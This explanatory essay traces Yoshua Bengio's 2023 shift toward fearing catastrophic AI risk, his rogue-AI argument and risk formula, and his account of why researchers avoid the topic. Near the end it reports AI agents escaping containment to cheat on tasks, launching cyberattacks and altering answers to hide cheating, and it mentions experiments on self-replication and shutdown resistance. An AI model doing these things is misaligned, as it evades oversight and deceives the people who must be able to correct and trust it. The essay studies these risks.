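# Yoshua Bengio on his change of mind about AI risk and his colleagues' reluctance to voice it

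## How Bengio changed his mind, by his own account

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of AI where large neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), ranks him as the most cited living scientist. For most of his career he worked on making machines smarter and gave little thought to whether that was dangerous. In early 2023 he concluded that AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of mass death or the collapse of democracy and human rights, and he has said so publicly ever since. He has also tried to explain why many of his colleagues do not share that fear or do not voice it, starting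 from what he noticed in himself.

Bengio gave his fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, posted on his website on 12 August 2023. He wrote it within months of the events, so it is better evidence than anything he has said since, though it is still only his own recollection of what he was thinking.

### Before 2023

According to *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (University Affairs, 2024), Bengio earned his doctorate at McGill University in Montreal in 1991. He worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and AT&T Bell Laboratories, then returned to the city to teach at the Université de Montréal. According to a 2023 profile in Time, he showed in 2003 that a neural network could learn the patterns of a language by predicting the next word, which is still how large language models such as ChatGPT begin their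 training. He later helped develop attention, a method today's language models depend on to focus on the relevant parts of their input. When Hinton went to Google and LeCun to what is now Meta, Bengio stayed at the university. He also founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute.

In the August post, Bengio dates the start of his research to 1986 and describes most of what followed as pure science. He hypothesized that a few simple principles, analogous to the laws of physics, could explain intelligence. He did not think about whether people might use the results to cause harm, because the systems in his lab were far from human ability and the work seemed detached from society. He now calls that attitude "wrong and short-sighted".

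About ten years before he wrote the post, companies took up deep learning in earnest, and he began to think about its social effects, mostly the good ones. He worked on drug discovery, climate change and the biases that can make a system discriminate. Conversations with social scientists led to the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. Patriquin (2023) recalls in *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry* that Bengio also called for the breakup of Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in 2017. His concerns then were discrimination, manipulative advertising, concentrated power and autonomous weapons, all of which can do harm while people remain in charge of the machines.

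Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts on its own, bothered him much less. In an autumn 2023 interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, published in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said he had first come across the idea about a decade earlier, and that one of his master's students, David Krueger, worried about it a great deal. Bengio did not pay it much attention. Then in 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a capable machine could be dangerous if its behaviour departs from what people intend. Bengio says he understood the argument "intellectually" but had not digested what it meant for him and his career, and he carried on as before.

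Bengio's August post gives two explanations for why he did not take AI risk seriously earlier. The first is that he did not believe the risk was near. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries off, that society would collect large benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for a kind of system nobody could yet describe. The second is avoidance, which means not examining a possibility because it is painful or inconvenient to believe. He was "somehow looking the other way" because he felt good about his work and wanted to go on feeling good about it. Someone with no stake in the matter could have looked at the AI of 2019 and reached the same estimate, so it is hard to know how much avoidance affected his view. I doubt that Bengio could measure it either.

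### The winter of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures. He found that some unusual prompts produced incoherent answers, which fit his view that neural networks were still far from slow, deliberate reasoning. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning system 2, to distinguish it from fast intuition, and Bengio had been trying for years to give neural networks this ability.

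Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language and, in his view, were more or less passing the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people talking with it cannot tell it from a person. Bengio had not expected that so soon, and says that many others had not either. He explains in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that the milestone troubled him because Turing had thought that machines with our command of language would be close to overtaking us.

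GPT-4, the successor model that OpenAI released in March 2023, was worse news for his old view, because it was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio and others had argued in papers that system 2 abilities needed ingredients that deep learning did not have. Yet here was progress on exactly those abilities, and as far as he could judge OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental. It had probably just used more computing power and trained for longer, or on more and better data. (This was a guess on his part. OpenAI did not publish how it built the model.)

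Bengio's last reason came from his own research, and few other people had it. For more than two years he had been working on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If scale alone had brought the networks this far, and he was already working on what they still lacked, then "decades to centuries" no longer looked right.

He also adopted Hinton's point that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would not stay at the human level for long, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people can share it through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. He noticed how easily people could adapt a harmless chatbot to malicious ends, or turn it into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, as the makers of AutoGPT had just shown. He started to read the AI safety literature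 more seriously and became convinced that nobody knew how to make such an agent controllable. He published an argument based on this reasoning in May and June.

Time reports that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, then spent the winter and much of the spring adjusting. In his August post, he describes first looking for the flaws, as a researcher does by reflex, and then growing concerned gradually. The two accounts agree that the adjustment was slow but differ about his first reaction, as recollections often do.

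### How far away he thought it was

Bengio has described his earlier estimate of the time to human-level AI in several ways. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, dated 24 June 2023, he says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. A month later, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that leading researchers, including himself, had revised their estimates, which had previously put human-level AI "decades or even centuries away". In August he gave the earlier estimate as "decades to centuries". When Lovely put the 20–100 year range to him that autumn, he said "Yeah, exactly".

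At the near end these agree, since 20 years is two decades. At the far end they are a century or more apart.

The new estimate also varies, though less obviously. Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years in both June and August, but he called it a 95% confidence interval in June and held it with 90% confidence in August. Read strictly, this doubled his probability of being wrong, from 5% to 10%, in seven weeks. The June range is also for superhuman intelligence (in his usage, AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks), while the August range is for human-level AI. He expects superhuman intelligence to follow quickly from human-level AI, so he may not have thought the difference worth marking.

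The numbers seem to be round, and the "before" figures in particular seem to be reconstructions, which he wrote down only after he had stopped believing them, though nothing here suggests bad faith. They are good evidence that his expected timeline shortened several-fold in a few months, but not for any exact starting or ending figure. An earlier remark offers some support. University Affairs reports that in 2012 he called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, and added that people should ask him again in ten years.

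An exchange in April 2026 shows how imprecise such memories can be. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled Bengio telling The New York Times in 2019 that worries about loss of control were "completely delusional". Bengio said he had not used those words. Wiblin then suggested that he had said "ridiculous", perhaps about the Terminator films in particular, and Bengio thought that was probably right.

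He has since become less willing to give a range. In the podcast that The Singju Post transcribed, published in February 2026, he called himself "fairly agnostic about timelines", but he pointed to a trend in measurements by the evaluation group METR. If it continued, AI would reach human level in planning in about five years, around 2031, which is within his 2023 range of 2028 to 2043.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

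His first public step, before any of these numbers, was to co-sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, on 29 March 2023. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, the signatories asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They did not ask for an end to AI development, so University Affairs overstates the request when it reports that he called for "a complete halt to research". The Future of Life Institute listed him first among the prominent signatories in its published copy of the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

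Bengio explained himself that April in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, which was written at the time and supports the main point of his August account. He says that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion, and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He worried that machines could now pass for people in conversation, which somebody could use against democracy, and that more powerful tools might concentrate power in a few companies or countries. He also thought commercial competition since ChatGPT was pushing firms to drop their habits of openness and care. He had little hope that the companies would pause, but he wanted to start a public discussion.

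Extinction plays only a small part in Bengio's argument in April. He mentions autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, and says there is no guarantee that nobody will build them, but the danger he calls likely is people misusing the tools through malice or carelessness. He also distances himself from "long-termism", the school of thought that gives great weight to the far future. He says he disagrees with much of what its adherents have written about existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He argues that remote risks are uncertain and should not lead people to neglect harm to those alive today. In public he was sometimes already going further. Patriquin, writing on 17 April, quotes him as saying that AI could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years.

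By the end of May he had signed a second text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) quotes the statement, which does not call for a pause or any particular law. Bengio's August post discusses only the first letter and does not explain why he signed the second, but he makes a similar comparison there, writing of catastrophic misuse "on par with nuclear war and pandemics". The sequence fits his account of himself. He signed the pause letter mostly because he was worried about misuse and speed, then read the literature on control, and within two months signed the statement on extinction.

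### The word "lost"

On 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, the BBC published an interview with Bengio under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. It quotes him as saying "You could say I feel lost", and adding that one has to keep going and engage with others. The quotation is in the first archived version of the article, so it wasn't added later, and it is still in a version from two weeks afterwards. Other outlets repeated it at once. Pringle's piece for Fortune put it in the headline the same day, and the Business Post's headline, *'I feel lost'*, left out the qualifying "You could say".

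Bengio opens the August post by rejecting the headline, a statement he says he never made to the BBC or anyone else. He writes that he "actually said" the situation is emotionally challenging for people inside the field, especially for someone who, like him, has built a career and an identity on the idea of bringing something useful to humanity. He meant that he was changing his mind about whether his work matched his values.

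The BBC article has a shorter form of that sentence, directly before "You could say I feel lost". Bengio and the BBC therefore agree on one sentence of the interview, but perhaps not on the next. Bengio denies the headline, which ties the feeling to his life's work, and does not mention the quotation in the body of the article. He may have said the words and objected to how an editor presented them, or he may be denying that he said them at all. Only the recording could settle it. In January 2026 a podcast host told him she had heard he used to be "lost and pessimistic", and he answered without disputing the word, though guests often let a host's phrasing pass.

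Nobody disputes that Bengio was in distress. He told Time that summer that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

### How he tells it now

In 2023 Bengio attributed his change of mind mainly to evidence. His grandson, then 20 months old, appears only late in the August post, as a reason he cannot put his thoughts about AI risk aside. His later accounts focus on his family. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk, he says he knew some of the safety arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild. He says "love, not fear" made him change course. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off. He said he had done this because he wanted to feel good about his work,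 and not because of money. Citing a Buddhist idea, he said that reason alone is too weak to overcome such an emotion and that it takes another emotion to counter it.

Both versions can be true. New evidence may have changed his forecast, and his family may have made the danger harder to ignore. Still, the later version emphasizes a truth he was avoiding rather than a forecast that turned out wrong, and he had told the story many times by then. There are other signs that it changed with retelling. In August 2023 he wrote that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. In 2024 he told University Affairs that in the field's early days "only a few nuts like me" were urging care. He may have been thinking of different dangers, but I would trust the earlier, less flattering statement.

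Bengio has become more explicit about his regret. 80,000 Hours introduced him in 2026 as someone with a solution to offer, but *AI Pioneer Admits* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him telling Bloomberg that June that he "should have been seeing ahead" earlier. The chapter list that CEOInterviews gives for *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, a conversation with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, includes his regret about not speaking up sooner. He seems to regret mostly that he failed to see the danger, rather than that he failed to speak about it, since nothing in his account of the years before 2023 suggests that he privately believed a catastrophe was near and kept quiet.

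Although Bengio has regrets, he said in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and did not know how to fix the problem. His outlook changed because of his work at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that learns to judge what is true and has no goals of its own. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, and in September the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million.

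Bengio has not returned to his old view. His optimism concerns one technical problem, how to build a system without hidden goals. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter.

The dates of his press coverage can also mislead. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Bengio warns of extinction within ten years. The article first appeared in Fortune on 1 October 2025, but Fortune now also carries it with the date 12 May 2026, which makes it look as if he had returned to despair four months after the hopeful interview. He did express alarm more recently, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In that September 2026 interview, he said that the destruction of humanity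 was one extreme possibility and that society needed time to put safeguards in place, but also that people could still steer the world somewhere better.

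## The argument he published in May and June 2023

Bengio set out his reasons in two posts on his website. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), dated 23 May, presents definitions, hypotheses and claims almost like a proof. In the second post, an FAQ he dated 24 June, he argues with an imaginary sceptic and gives a formula for estimating the danger. Most of the ideas come from the safety literature he had been reading, and he credits Stuart Russell and others for them.

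### From brains to rogue AI

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system capable of actions that would be disastrous for much of humanity. He says none existed when he wrote. His argument that one is possible starts from two hypotheses.

Hypothesis 1 is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Bengio thinks that to reject it, someone would have to believe in a supernatural ingredient or deny computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of computations that any suitable hardware could carry out. Some people deny functionalism because they doubt that a computer could be conscious. In a 2024 follow-up, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds that the danger depends on a system's abilities and goals, whether or not it is conscious.

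Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally overtake us because of its hardware. It could share what it learns with its copies, as in Hinton's argument, and read the whole internet, which no person can. Bengio estimates that a brain uses about 12 watts, and a cluster of 10,000 chips for training language models about a million watts. He concedes that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks.

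He then makes three claims:

- Claim 1: people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, already produces goal-directed systems, so only the superintelligence is missing.
- Claim 2: such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals were aligned with human values well enough to guarantee that it avoids harming us. Asked to fix climate change, for example, it might design a virus that kills much of humanity, since people are the main obstacle.
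- Claim 3: people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence.

Claim 3 is about what people could do, and Bengio says it does not mean they will. Claim 2 is also weaker than it sounds, because "potentially rogue" only means that a system could cause a catastrophe, and something smarter than everyone, with no guarantee of good behaviour, could do so more or less by definition. Bengio gives no date or probability for any of the claims.

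Bengio overlooks this once, when he writes a few paragraphs later that discovering the recipe for a rogue AI is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3". Claim 3 is about what follows after people know the principles, and it gives no reason to think they will find them.

### Who would build one, and why

Bengio thought the quickest route to a rogue AI was for someone who wanted mass harm to build one on purpose. Hatred, conspiracy theories and psychosis already lead some people to violence, but such people are rare and usually lack the means to kill on a large scale. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. A nuclear bomb, by comparison, takes enormous capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. Bengio did not expect built-in safeguards to stop such a person, because users had found ways around ChatGPT's within months. This scenario does not depend on any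 theory about what goals machines might have, and solving alignment would not prevent it, since the builder could leave the solution out.

His next route is an accident. A system with a harmless goal can adopt a harmful subgoal that helps achieve it. A military AI told to destroy an enemy's computer networks might determine that it needs more data and experience first, and then treat the people in its way as obstacles. The goal may also be a poor stand-in for what people want. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the post that May, gives the example of training a system to keep people scrolling because their wellbeing is hard to measure. The extreme case is what researchers call wireheading, where a system seizes control of its own reward and then acts mostly to keep it.

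Bengio compares this to corporations. Society wants useful products from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law, so they look for loopholes and lobby to change the law. The comparison shows how an instruction can fail to match its purpose, but it is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because people have lived with corporations for centuries. Bengio answers that an AI could be smarter than any corporation and could act without people to carry out its orders. He admits that this route is less well understood than deliberate malice.

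Competition could also produce a rogue AI without anyone intending harm or making an obvious mistake. Companies and armies keep whatever works best, and a system that can act on its own often works better than one that has to wait for permission. Bengio thinks this competition would select for autonomy much as evolution selects for fitness.

His proposed remedies follow from these routes. He wanted governments to ban giving autonomy to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he preferred AI that only answers questions. He also called for worldwide mental health care, much less inequality and an end to war, partly to reduce the number of people who might want to build a rogue AI. He rejected a global surveillance state because he expected it to put keeping power ahead of preventing a catastrophe.

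### The poll in the FAQ

Bengio's May post leaves open how likely any of this is, but his FAQ offers a way to estimate it. The main part of the FAQ has 22 questions from a sceptic who sees nothing to worry about, with answers from someone who is worried. He says he wrote the FAQ partly for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He once held some of the sceptic's views. He replies "I used to think exactly like this" when the sceptic objects that nobody can make safety rules for a machine nobody can describe yet.

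Before the questions, he asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way:

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the probability, given A, that someone will intentionally tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
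- PC is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- PD is the probability, given A and at least one of B and C, that existing defences will protect us.

The overall risk is then approximately:

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose a researcher puts PA at 0.5, PB at 0.4, PC at 0.5 and PD at 0.8. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the chance of at least one is 0.7. The defences fail with probability 0.2, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%. A colleague who agrees on everything else but puts PD at 0.95 gets 1.75%, a quarter as much.

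The formula treats B and C as independent given A, but they probably are not, because both become more likely if powerful AI is cheap and unguarded. With the first researcher's numbers, the risk is 5% if B and C overlap as much as possible and 9% if they overlap as little as possible. This difference matters less than the disagreement over defences.

Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. This is roughly right if everyone with access is equally dangerous and acts independently, in which case the 7% falls to about 0.012%, a factor of nearly 600. But armies and large companies would probably keep their access, and he expects competition to push them towards autonomous systems. Restricting access would therefore reduce the risk from lone attackers (PB) much more than the risk from careless institutions (PC).

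The poll is most useful for showing where two people disagree. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away will give a low PA, while someone who expects it soon but trusts our defences will give a high PD, and they need quite different arguments. Bengio tried it on AI researchers he knew and says their answers suggested that the missing pieces might be found within a decade, but he gives no figures.

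The answers are still guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine such odds. In 2024 Bengio compared such expert estimates to economists' long-term predictions, which he thinks deserve some trust but should not drive policy alone. The poll also has no question about how much risk is acceptable, so two people could give identical answers and still disagree about what to do. Bengio told Wiblin in 2026 that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly was unacceptable to him, so the colleague's 1.75% would not reassure him.

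### Objections and replies

In the first three questions of the FAQ, the sceptic argues that AI lacks fundamental pieces. The sceptic says that current systems have no intentions, that the gap may take decades or centuries to close, and that researchers who solve one problem often find another. Bengio agrees that pieces are missing. He says his concern does not depend on scale being enough, because well-funded groups are working on every gap and might succeed within a few years. On making rules in advance, he points out that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and that some rules on biological agents apply whichever pathogen appears.

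This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the problem, since not knowing when something will arrive is no reason to assume it will arrive late. It is a weaker argument that the risk is high, because a sceptic can grant that superhuman AI might come within ten years and still put PA at 0.05, which lowers the 7% to 0.7%. Bengio also says that a virus, the least intelligent entity there is, could destroy humanity. This shows that something can be deadly without being clever, but a virus is dangerous because it copies itself and spreads, which no AI could do on its own in 2023.

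The objection about defence is harder for him to answer. In question 7, the sceptic argues that most AIs would be in the hands of decent people and could help fight the occasional rogue. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader wrote that Bengio's argument works only if a rogue AI could defeat a humanity that has superhuman or near-superhuman AI of its own, and not just the humanity of 2023. The reader listed some reasons it might be able to: alignment might be too hard for anyone to build trustworthy AI defenders, attack might be easier than defence, or careful people might hold back while reckless ones go ahead.

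The poll includes this step as PD, but the phrase "existing defensive measures" is ambiguous. It could mean the defences of 2023, which would exclude the AI defenders the reader had in mind, or whatever defences exist when the rogue AI appears, which would include them. On the second reading, the whole argument may depend on PD.

Bengio replied in June that he would restrict only systems nobody had shown to be safe, and agreed that safe ones could help. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, scales it up and gets a system so far ahead of everyone else's that no defender would be able to match it. As well as proposing restrictions, he asked the US Senate a month later to fund research on countermeasures in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight.

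The strength of his reply depends on how likely the jump is, and he concedes that society might adapt if progress were slow enough. Bruce Schneier's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), published three weeks before the FAQ, takes the opposite view. Schneier, a security expert, expected to see new dangers "long before they get here" and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that annoying machines would come well before murderous ones.

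By 2024 Bengio had a better answer, one that did not depend on a jump. An attacker can choose the weapon that is hardest to defend against. It could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, and the pathogen would spread while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies hesitate to use such weapons because they might kill their own side, but an AI trying to eliminate humanity would not have that reason to hesitate. This is a reason not to assume that PD is high, though it does not show that PD is low.

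In question 16, the sceptic says that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does and the people who suffer it. Bengio called this "a very important point" but rejected choosing between present and future harms. He compared it to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change already causes droughts. He said that audits, oversight and testing help with both kinds of harm. He also thought the publicity about extinction was doing more for regulation of present harms than any earlier effort, citing recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak.

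Bengio is convincing about the shared mechanisms of regulation. His claim about attention had much weaker support, since two leaders' declarations are not laws and reveal little about who benefits. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on Schneier's website that October, names Bengio among people whose vision of AI is a "godlike, superintelligent, ungovernable entity". That was the picture that reached the public, rather than one of audits. Bengio wrote in 2024 that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would draw all the attention away from other issues.

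A later decision suggests that they had a point, since even a report that over 100 experts helped to produce had to choose which risks to cover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that Bengio chairs, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The change was meant to complement the work of other bodies, such as a new UN panel, which is a reasonable motive, and the report kept sections on jobs and human autonomy.

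### How his premises look in late 2026

In 2023 Bengio named reasoning as the main thing AI lacked, and he wrote that language models had "little or no agency". No hidden obstacle of the kind sceptics proposed has delayed progress on reasoning for long. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models had achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Much of the improvement came from further training after the initial run and from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. This is close to what he suggested in the FAQ, that "minor algorithmic changes" might fill the gap in a few years.

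Developers have gone on to build AI agents, more or less the opposite of what Bengio recommended in May 2023. According to the February report, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They have improved a great deal since then.

Some of these agents have also misbehaved in ways he described in advance. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he said that agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. This looks like the accidental route, where a system given an ordinary task uses harmful means to complete it. It also fits Schneier's expectation that warnings would come first. Warnings help only if people act on them, and Bengio told the Council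 that the companies were still racing.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Bengio had not called them one. Two weeks earlier, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he described them as "a real-world preview" of losing control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that August, is more cautious. It summarises recent experiments on autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and agents that improve the software they run on. It treats the results as early evidence about separate abilities, and describes current systems as still unable to cause a full loss of control. That last judgement comes from the International AI Safety Report, so it may not reflect the incidents Bengio told the Council about.

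Nobody has shown an AI that combines these abilities and keeps going while people try hard to stop it. Bengio described that threshold in an undated podcast for the World Economic Forum, saying that if AIs could use their hacking skills to copy themselves onto many computers, "we could not just pull the plug". According to the Singapore document, people could also lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, which would then not need to escape.

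## What he says keeps AI researchers from facing or voicing the risk

Early in his August 2023 post, Bengio asks how he and his colleagues can disagree so strongly about AI's major risks when they are mostly rational people who share humanist values. He has offered several different answers, there and in interviews up to 2026. A researcher who never mentions catastrophe may think it very unlikely (disbelief), may avoid thinking about it, as Bengio noticed he had done himself (avoidance), or may be worried but keep quiet (self-censorship). These look the same from outside, and Bengio often moves between them without saying so.

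### Wanting the work to be good

Bengio most often cites self-image as the barrier. He wrote in August that researchers who accept the argument for catastrophic risk have to question their own role and the value of their work. Most people want to see themselves as good, and that belief also gives them the energy to work. So when it occurs to them that they may have helped build something terribly destructive, they brush the thought aside or look for a reassuring argument. Bengio struggled with this temptation himself that year, and wrote that on some days he still wished he could give in to it.

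He gave a shorter version on The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, when the host, David Remnick, asked why the field had not seen the danger sooner. Bengio answered that most researchers had expected something as competent as ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. He added that people find it "more psychologically comfortable" to think their work is good for humanity than to think it could be destructive. The first part of his answer is that researchers didn't believe such AI was close, a mistaken forecast that can be explained without appealing to their motives.

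On the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, Bengio gave two more reasons. He said that people who have publicly claimed AI will be fine find it hard to retreat, because they want to feel good about what they said in the past. The danger is also easy to forget, because people look outside, see no robots killing anyone and go back to their immediate worries, much as they do with climate change. This second reason is closer to inattention than avoidance, since a person can lose track of a remote danger without finding it painful.

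The self-image explanation does not easily explain why some researchers changed their minds and others did not. Nearly everyone who builds AI would like the work to be good, including those who now warn about it. Bengio wanted this as much in early 2022 as in 2023, and ChatGPT was what changed in between. Hinton had put as much of his life into neural networks and also changed his mind, while LeCun did not. A motive that all three men share cannot explain why they came to disagree. Bengio now credits love for his children for his own change of mind, but that cannot explain the disagreement either, since plenty of unworried researchers love theirs too. He admitted on the podcast that he does not know why such an emotion works for some people and not for others.

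### Unread arguments and scenarios nobody can simulate

In the autumn 2023 interview that Obsolete published, Garrison Lovely asked how the machine-learning community now saw existential risk. Bengio said that something like 0.1% of people used to pay attention to the question and "maybe now it's 5%", and laughed. He added that most still felt uncomfortable about it.

These were offhand guesses, and he mentioned no survey or count behind them. They were also guesses about how many researchers were paying attention to the question. Someone can study it carefully and decide that the danger is small, so a rise to 5% does not mean that 5% of the field agreed with him. The majority's discomfort is even harder to interpret, since people may be uneasy with a subject because it frightens them, seems silly to them, or is something they have no idea how to judge.

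Bengio explained the discomfort by saying that people have to read about the topic before the risks make sense. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he might have answered that we would just build the machines to do what we want. In 2026 he still thought it was common for people to doubt the risks because they didn't know the subject. He told 80,000 Hours that many machine-learning researchers have not taken the time to read the safety papers, which makes it easy for them to dismiss people who worry as taking science fiction too seriously.

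If he is right, reading should change minds, and there is some sign that it does. Wiblin recalled an experiment in which people read essays explaining the control problem from many different angles. The essays all worked reasonably and about equally well, as if what mattered was spending some time on the question. Bengio said he has the most success when he can talk with someone for hours, almost one-to-one.

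But the people in that experiment were not AI researchers with careers at stake, and reading Russell's book in 2019 had not changed Bengio's own course. LeCun fits even less well, since he has heard the case. Bengio mentions in his July 2024 post that the two have had many debates. Also, people who already suspect a danger are more likely to read about it, so the well-read would be more worried than average even if reading changed nobody's mind.

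Bengio has more sympathy for researchers' unease about reasoning without experiments. He told Lovely that climate scientists can run models of the future, but he cannot simulate how people will behave and how research will progress. He had argued at more length in August that AI researchers are used to running many experiments, with controls and statistics, before they draw a conclusion. There is no record of people dealing with machines smarter than they are, so on this question researchers have to reason more like social scientists.

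This is the most respectable of the barriers he names, because a researcher who withholds judgement when nothing can be measured is not necessarily avoiding the risk. In July 2024 Bengio replied that the only numbers available are experts' subjective probabilities, and that arguments without numbers should count too. That is reasonable advice for a government, but a scientist who followed it would have to relax a habit that has served the field well.

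### Money, competition and status

Bengio barely mentions money in his August 2023 explanation. That autumn, when Lovely asked why companies were pursuing superintelligence although polls showed that most Americans opposed it, Bengio first answered that it might make the companies "super, super rich". But when Lovely asked whether he meant the profit motive, he said no. He said many people at the companies were quite conscious of the danger and had signed the extinction statement, but were betting that they could build machines that were both safe and very powerful.

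None of the usual explanations fits those people. They have looked at the risk, believe it exists, and have said so in public, yet they keep building AI. Bengio also mentioned a small minority who want machines that are smarter than us and have their own interests. They may agree with him about what will happen but not think it would be bad.

By July 2024 he was more critical of commercial interests, writing that arguments for speeding AI up often come from extremely rich people and from technology lobbies with money at stake. He also thought that, because future risks are so uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem. In this account the developers are avoiding the thought of the risk, but the lobbyists may not be, since people can lobby for a position whether or not they believe it.

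In September 2024 Bengio gave an interview to the podcast Machines Like Us, which its host, Taylor Owen, then summarised in the weekly series *GZERO AI Video*. According to Owen, Bengio was concerned about incentives, from executives such as LeCun "potentially downplaying risk" to academic labs that mostly work on making AI more powerful. The words are Owen's, and "potentially" is a large qualification. Owen also reports that Bengio thinks people exaggerate the scientific divide, because he and LeCun agree that the danger is possible but differ on when it might arrive and whether industry can contain it. On that description, LeCun simply has a different estimate, and incentives may not be needed to explain the disagreement.

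In 2026 Bengio returned to a psychological explanation. Wiblin remarked that many people with no financial stake are just as unworried, so money does not seem to predict a person's view. Bengio agreed, and described an unconscious pull towards thoughts that make us feel good. When Wiblin objected that he himself was often drawn to negative thoughts, Bengio said that the pull affects a lot of people but is not always the strongest influence.

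He did still think competition influenced the companies. He said they had not taken up his proposal for safer AI because they put all their attention into small improvements to the current recipe, for fear of falling behind. He did not think this came from ill will.

Bengio says many of his students seem to understand him and generally agree that AI is dangerous, but then think about their careers, their families and a good salary. This surprised him. Ten or 15 years ago, people left his group with a doctorate for far lower pay and were less anxious about it. He guessed that very high salaries have become a mark of status that students feel they have to reach. When Wiblin pointed out that safety work pays well by any normal standard, Bengio replied that it does not pay as much.

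### The taboo

Of the people Bengio describes, his students come closest to believing in the danger and keeping quiet about it, but he does not say that they hide their views. They evidently talk to him about it, and in 2023 he told Remnick's listeners that they were concerned. They are weighing well-paid jobs against their worries, but someone who takes such a job can still say openly that the field is dangerous.

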